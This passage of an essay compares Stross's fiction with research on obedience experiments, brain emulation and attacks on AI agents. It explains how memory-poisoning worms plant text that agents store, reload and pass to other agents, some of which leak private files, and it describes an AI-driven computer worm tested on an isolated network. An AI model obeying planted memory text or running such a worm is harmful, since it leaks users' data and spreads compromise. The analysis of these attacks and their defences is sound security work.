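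The psychology behind the points system is also weaker than Stross believed. In his speech he described Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another man electric shocks of increasing strength. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Stross said that perhaps 35 to 40 percent of the volunteers went on to a dangerous or possibly fatal level, that they received $25, and that Harvard undergraduates were more obedient than working-class men. In Milgram (1963), however, the subjects were 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, with jobs ranging from labourer to engineer, and Milgram paid them $4.50 each. Milgram (1981), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that 26 of the 40, or 65%, gave the highest shock.

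So Stross understated the best-known result, but that result came from only one version of the experiment. Haslam and Reicher (2012) report in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* that the share of participants who gave the maximum shock ranged from none to nearly everyone across about 30 variants, and that most participants overall stopped before that point. Lönnqvist (2026) adds in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that many participants doubted whether the shocks were real.

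Stross also said that the Stanford study ended two days into a five-day run, but Zimbardo had planned two weeks and stopped after six days. The more serious problem is that Zimbardo, as Haslam and Reicher note, told the guards at their orientation that they could create fear and a sense of arbitrary control, and that "We're going to take away their individuality". Lönnqvist describes coaching on details such as blindfolds and strip searches. This coaching was largely missing from the published conclusion that aggression came naturally with the uniform. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Le Texier (2019) used the study's archives and interviews with 15 participants to question its scientific merit further.

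Haslam and Reicher ran their own prison study with the BBC, without coaching the guards. It lasted eight days, though Stross told his audience that it had been cancelled after two. The guards did not automatically adopt their role, and the prisoners united and overturned the hierarchy. Later a committed group planned a harsher hierarchy. Haslam and Reicher conclude that people oppress others when they identify with a cause and with the leaders who promote it. In their account, Milgram's participants tended to continue when the experimenter appealed to the needs of science and to refuse when he said they had no choice.

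This suits the Glasshouse better than the idea that roles corrupt whoever occupies them. Yourdon and Fiore present their prison as research into a lost age, so a participant who enforces the rules can believe he is helping to recover history. But this appeal does not persuade Reeve, who keeps resisting despite pressure from the points and the neighbours. She obeys only after the experimenters edit her.

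## Attacks on emulated brains and on the memories of AI agents

Brain emulation is the real project closest to what an A-gate does with a traveller. An emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave like it. In 2013 Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Anders Sandberg, who had co-written a roadmap for the technology, tried to work out what would make emulation dangerous.

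Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners can keep control of their processor time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. The likely reason is that someone who could break into computers could run a million copies of one emulated engineer or soldier.

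Eckersley and Sandberg thought that publishing researchers' methods and code would make emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They leaned towards the first view and tentatively recommended open research.

They also argued that emulation would be safer if it came soon, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. It did not come soon, and processors have become much faster. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) names memory and the links between chips, rather than raw processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. By Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning, the delay has probably made emulation riskier.

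Their argument is mostly about stolen computers, whereas Stross's worm leaves people running and changes what they know. Sandberg discussed that danger in another 2014 paper. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes his warning that an emulated person's mind "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system". Someone could also copy the mind without the person noticing.

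Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child with a hidden implant, through which one man, Balthasar, can kill the child or alter its personality. Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world always acts justly, but must refuse if everyone is cruel. Real people fall somewhere between, so Chomanski treats the safety of emulated minds as a problem of institutions. Chomanski prefers many competing institutions to a single central authority, because a person is less at the mercy of others when several independent parties can supply what they need.

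The providers' software would also have to be independent, or a single worm could infect every provider, as Curious Yellow infected the A-gates of many polities.

### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the right outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. A worm could therefore delete that memory only from the emulation.

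Researchers map a brain's wiring by fixing the brain chemically after death, cutting it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice. The scan destroys the original, as an A-gate's does, but nobody can rebuild the brain from the images. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete wiring map, which was of a tiny worm, to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

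Recording the activity of a living brain is further behind than mapping its neurons. No method has captured every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Without such recordings, modellers have to guess much of how the mapped neurons behave.

The most advanced demonstrations use fruit flies. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of a fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But the model's connections do not change with experience. As Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains, the fly therefore cannot form memories, so an attacker would have none to censor.

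In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The HHMI Janelia research centre, Google and others made the map, which includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord and so makes it easier to connect a model brain to a virtual body. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked at the code behind these demonstrations and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained too heavily on one track and made little use of what it saw. The map shows how many connections two neurons share, but not how strong or fast those connections are.

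Lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and colleagues connected the neural wiring of a nematode worm to the body of a virtual fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, even though its wiring came from a worm. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on the 2025 report, estimates that human brain emulation is a few decades away.

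### Poisoned memory files

AI agents already keep memories that strangers can influence. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps. The model does not remember earlier sessions, so the software around it saves notes in files and loads them into the model's input later. Many agents also run on a schedule, called a heartbeat, to read a list of pending tasks.

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's Morris II spread malicious, self-copying prompts among AI email assistants. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, studied what happens when such text also gets into an agent's files. The attacker they assume can only put text where an agent will read it, such as a group chat or a document, and cannot open the agent's files or exploit a software flaw.

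The agent copies the text, or a paraphrase of it, into its memory. At the next heartbeat the software loads the file, and the model takes the text as part of its instructions. It then posts a message that passes the text to other agents, which store it in turn. If f is the file, the attack needs a tainted write to f at time t_w, a read of f by the model at t_r and a harmful action at t_a, with

t_w < t_r < t_a.

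The agent has permission to take each step, and the second may come weeks after the first. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because the stored text does nothing until a model that can act on it reads it.

The researchers tested three open-source agent systems, whose names they withheld while the makers worked on fixes. An automated tool traced the systems' source code and found 31 places where stored material reaches the model. Of these, 26 feed into the part of the input where a user's requests appear, and five feed into the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. Models obeyed planted text more often when it appeared among the user's requests, probably because they mistook it for one. A second tool looked for wording that would keep its effect after other agents summarised it.

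In all three systems, a single message was enough for the attack to pass through a chain of three agents with no further human involvement. The attack also spread from one system to another without being adapted. An infected agent with few permissions could get a more powerful one to do what the attacker wanted, and some agents sent private files to outsiders.

Zha and Wang report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied 100% of the time. They don't give the number of trials, and both models were old by the time the paper appeared. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had much less success with newer models. Even with a script that overwrote the agent's files, their best text passed from one agent to the next about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 5% on GPT-5.4, and it failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. They had developed the text on Gemini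 3 Flash, so another text might do better on the other two. Still, they think a very powerful attack of this kind is very unlikely in the wild for now.

Later work has moved towards memory as the main route of attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that spread between the memories of different agents. It notes that earlier experiments mostly isolated one part of the problem. Some showed a false memory persisting in one assistant, and others showed text spreading through messages.

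Ordinary permissions give only partial protection. When Zha and Wang stopped an agent from sending messages, the infection stayed in the agent's files but could not spread. When they stopped it from writing files, the infection spread but did not last. Removing both abilities stopped the attack but also made the agent far less useful.

Their own defence, RTW-A, tracks where text came from. It treats anything an agent writes after reading untrusted material as tainted, and it has four parts:

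- The agent cannot reread a tainted file while it has the power to take high-risk actions.
- The files that define its identity and rules stay sealed while it runs, and only a trusted update, such as a signed one, can change them.
- New memories wait in a separate store until a fixed program, not the model, has checked their form and source.
- After reading something untrusted from outside, the agent temporarily loses the power to send messages or change lasting records without approval.

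Zha and Wang prove that no infection can complete the cycle under these rules. The proof assumes that the software catches every relevant read and action, that tainted files never lose their labels and that the agent starts from a clean state. In tests on one of the three systems, the defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated. They say normal work continued, but they have not yet published how much the defence slows an agent down. Under the rules, an agent that takes notes on an email could not simply reread them the next day and act on them, but this is a large part of what people want an assistant to do.

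### AI as the attacker's tool

The attacks on memory damage the AI agent itself. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead built a worm that uses an AI model to attack ordinary computers. The model examines each machine for a weakness, writes an attack to suit it and installs a copy of the worm. When the worm captures a machine with a powerful graphics processor, it can run the model there on behalf of copies on weaker machines.

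Guan and colleagues released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and small connected devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm used an openly available model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor.

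The model succeeded in 44% of its attempts to break in. When it failed, it had usually chosen a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. Other copies could try again after a failure. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed about 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³), although some machines were much harder to break into than others.

The laboratory network was easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had software to detect or fight an intruder. The main runs also ran the worm's model on a shared pool of processors. In a separate test, the worm set up both its model and a new copy of itself on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

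The worm has much in common with Wiley's decentralised design. Copies reserve targets so that no two attack the same machine, and they share the passwords they find. But Wiley's worm relied on its owner for new attacks. This one read public warnings about three flaws made public after its model was trained, and it broke into the affected machines in 41 of 67 attempts. It needs no owner after release, so a government could not stop it by arresting or threatening anyone.

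The worm also steals processor time to run a program that can reason, a small-scale version of what Eckersley and Sandberg feared. The experiment provides little evidence about how easy such theft would be on a well-defended network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden threats to AI agents, notes that patching, isolating machines and cancelling stolen passwords still stop the worm from spreading.

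Jack Clark, in *Import AI 467*, suggests releasing defensive agents onto the Internet as "white blood cells". Guan and colleagues propose a more limited version, in which defenders adapt the worm to find and patch weaknesses. Both ideas resemble Curious Blue and share its problem, since anyone who captured the defenders would have a worm of their own.

### Agent memory compared with Stross's worm

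| | Stross's worm | Attack on agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | An infected A-gate writes to the traveller's mind and netlink | The agent reads planted text and stores it |
| What changes | Memories disappear and a compulsion appears | False notes or instructions appear in files |
| Persistence | The netlink carries the worm from one journey to the next | The software reloads the files, even after a restart |
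| Spread | Travellers infect clean gates | Agents send messages that other agents store |
| Cure | Clean gates and a rewritten worm, after a war | Clean or restored files, and limits on what an agent may do after reading untrusted text |

In both cases the victim spreads the infection while going about ordinary business. Stross's travellers are unconscious and have no say in it, but an attacker has to get an AI agent to cooperate, more by deceiving it than by altering it directly. The failed attacks in *Mind Viruses* show that a model may not cooperate.

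Stross's worm removes history from people's heads, whereas Zha and Wang's attack adds text to an agent's files without changing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. An agent with a poisoned memory file therefore knows as much about the Second World War as it did before. It is more like the hero of Christopher Nolan's film *Memento* (2000), who cannot form new memories and trusts his own notes and tattoos. Someone who could change an agent's files could presumably also delete notes, and the agent, like Stross's victims, would then have no reason to miss what had been removed.

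Agent memory is usually readable text, which makes it far easier to check than a brain. An operator can compare today's file with last week's, or restore the old one, without relying on what the agent remembers. An ordinary backup can therefore serve as the kind of outside record that Robin found hard to get and even harder to trust.

To restore a clean backup, the operator has to know when the infection began, and the restored file will lack every legitimate note made since the backup. A search for the attacker's exact words may miss a paraphrase. Signatures protect the sealed instructions well, but they are less useful for notes, because a deceived agent would sign a false note as readily as a true one. An operator with thousands of agents might also use another AI model to inspect their files. That model would have to read the poisoned text, much as a military-grade A-gate has to process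 the infected traveller, so it should not be able to send messages or change records.

It is disputed whether the edit wrongs the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether even a faithful brain emulation would be someone who could be wronged. Chomanski assumes that emulations could be conscious, but reports Eric Mandelbaum's objection that consciousness may depend on the particular biology of neurons, which a model of their connections would leave out. Today's agents do not copy any brain, so no one can argue that they are conscious because they resemble a particular person, but some philosophers still take the possibility that they are conscious seriously.

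If agents have no experiences, an attack on their memories wrongs their users and owners, whose files leak and whose instructions aren't followed. If agents do have experiences, undoing the attack also needs a justification, because an operator who restores last week's memory file deletes a week of the agent's memories, which the agent may have been tricked into wanting to keep.
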